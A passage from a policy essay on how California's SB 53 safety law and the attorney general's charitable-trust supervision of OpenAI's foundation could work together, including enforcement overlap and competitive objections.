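The best case for using both a safety law and charity supervision is that the law can set a minimum for every developer, while supervision deals with promises that go beyond it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that the company uses only internally, which most of the document it wrote for SB 53 does not. Not For Private Gain also reports that OpenAI classified its Astra model as having critical hacking capabilities before it had added safeguards for such models to the Preparedness Framework. That might not break SB 53, but an attorney general who supervises the Foundation could ask its directors why they allowed it and whether they had considered anything besides the mission.

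A safety law would also make charity cases easier to prove. Directors who knowingly let their company break the law are failing in their duties, so if there were a clear breach of SB 53, the attorney general would not have to argue about what "safe" means in a charter. Texas's formula for charity care did much the same for hospitals.

In California the two kinds of enforcement already overlap. Public.Law's *Government Code section 12598* includes the Unfair Competition Law among the laws that the attorney general may use in charitable trust enforcement actions. The state's November 2026 suit relies on the same law. In principle, the state could use one case to seek penalties from the company and changes to the foundation's committee.

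OpenAI could fairly object that such enforcement would leave it more closely supervised than its competitors because it had kept a charity in control. Founders might then avoid charitable parents and choose a structure more like Anthropic's. The objection is strongest if attorneys general use charity law to set technical standards for one company, and much weaker if they only ask whether directors heard their staff's warnings and kept profit out of the decision, since OpenAI agreed to that rule in return for its restructuring.
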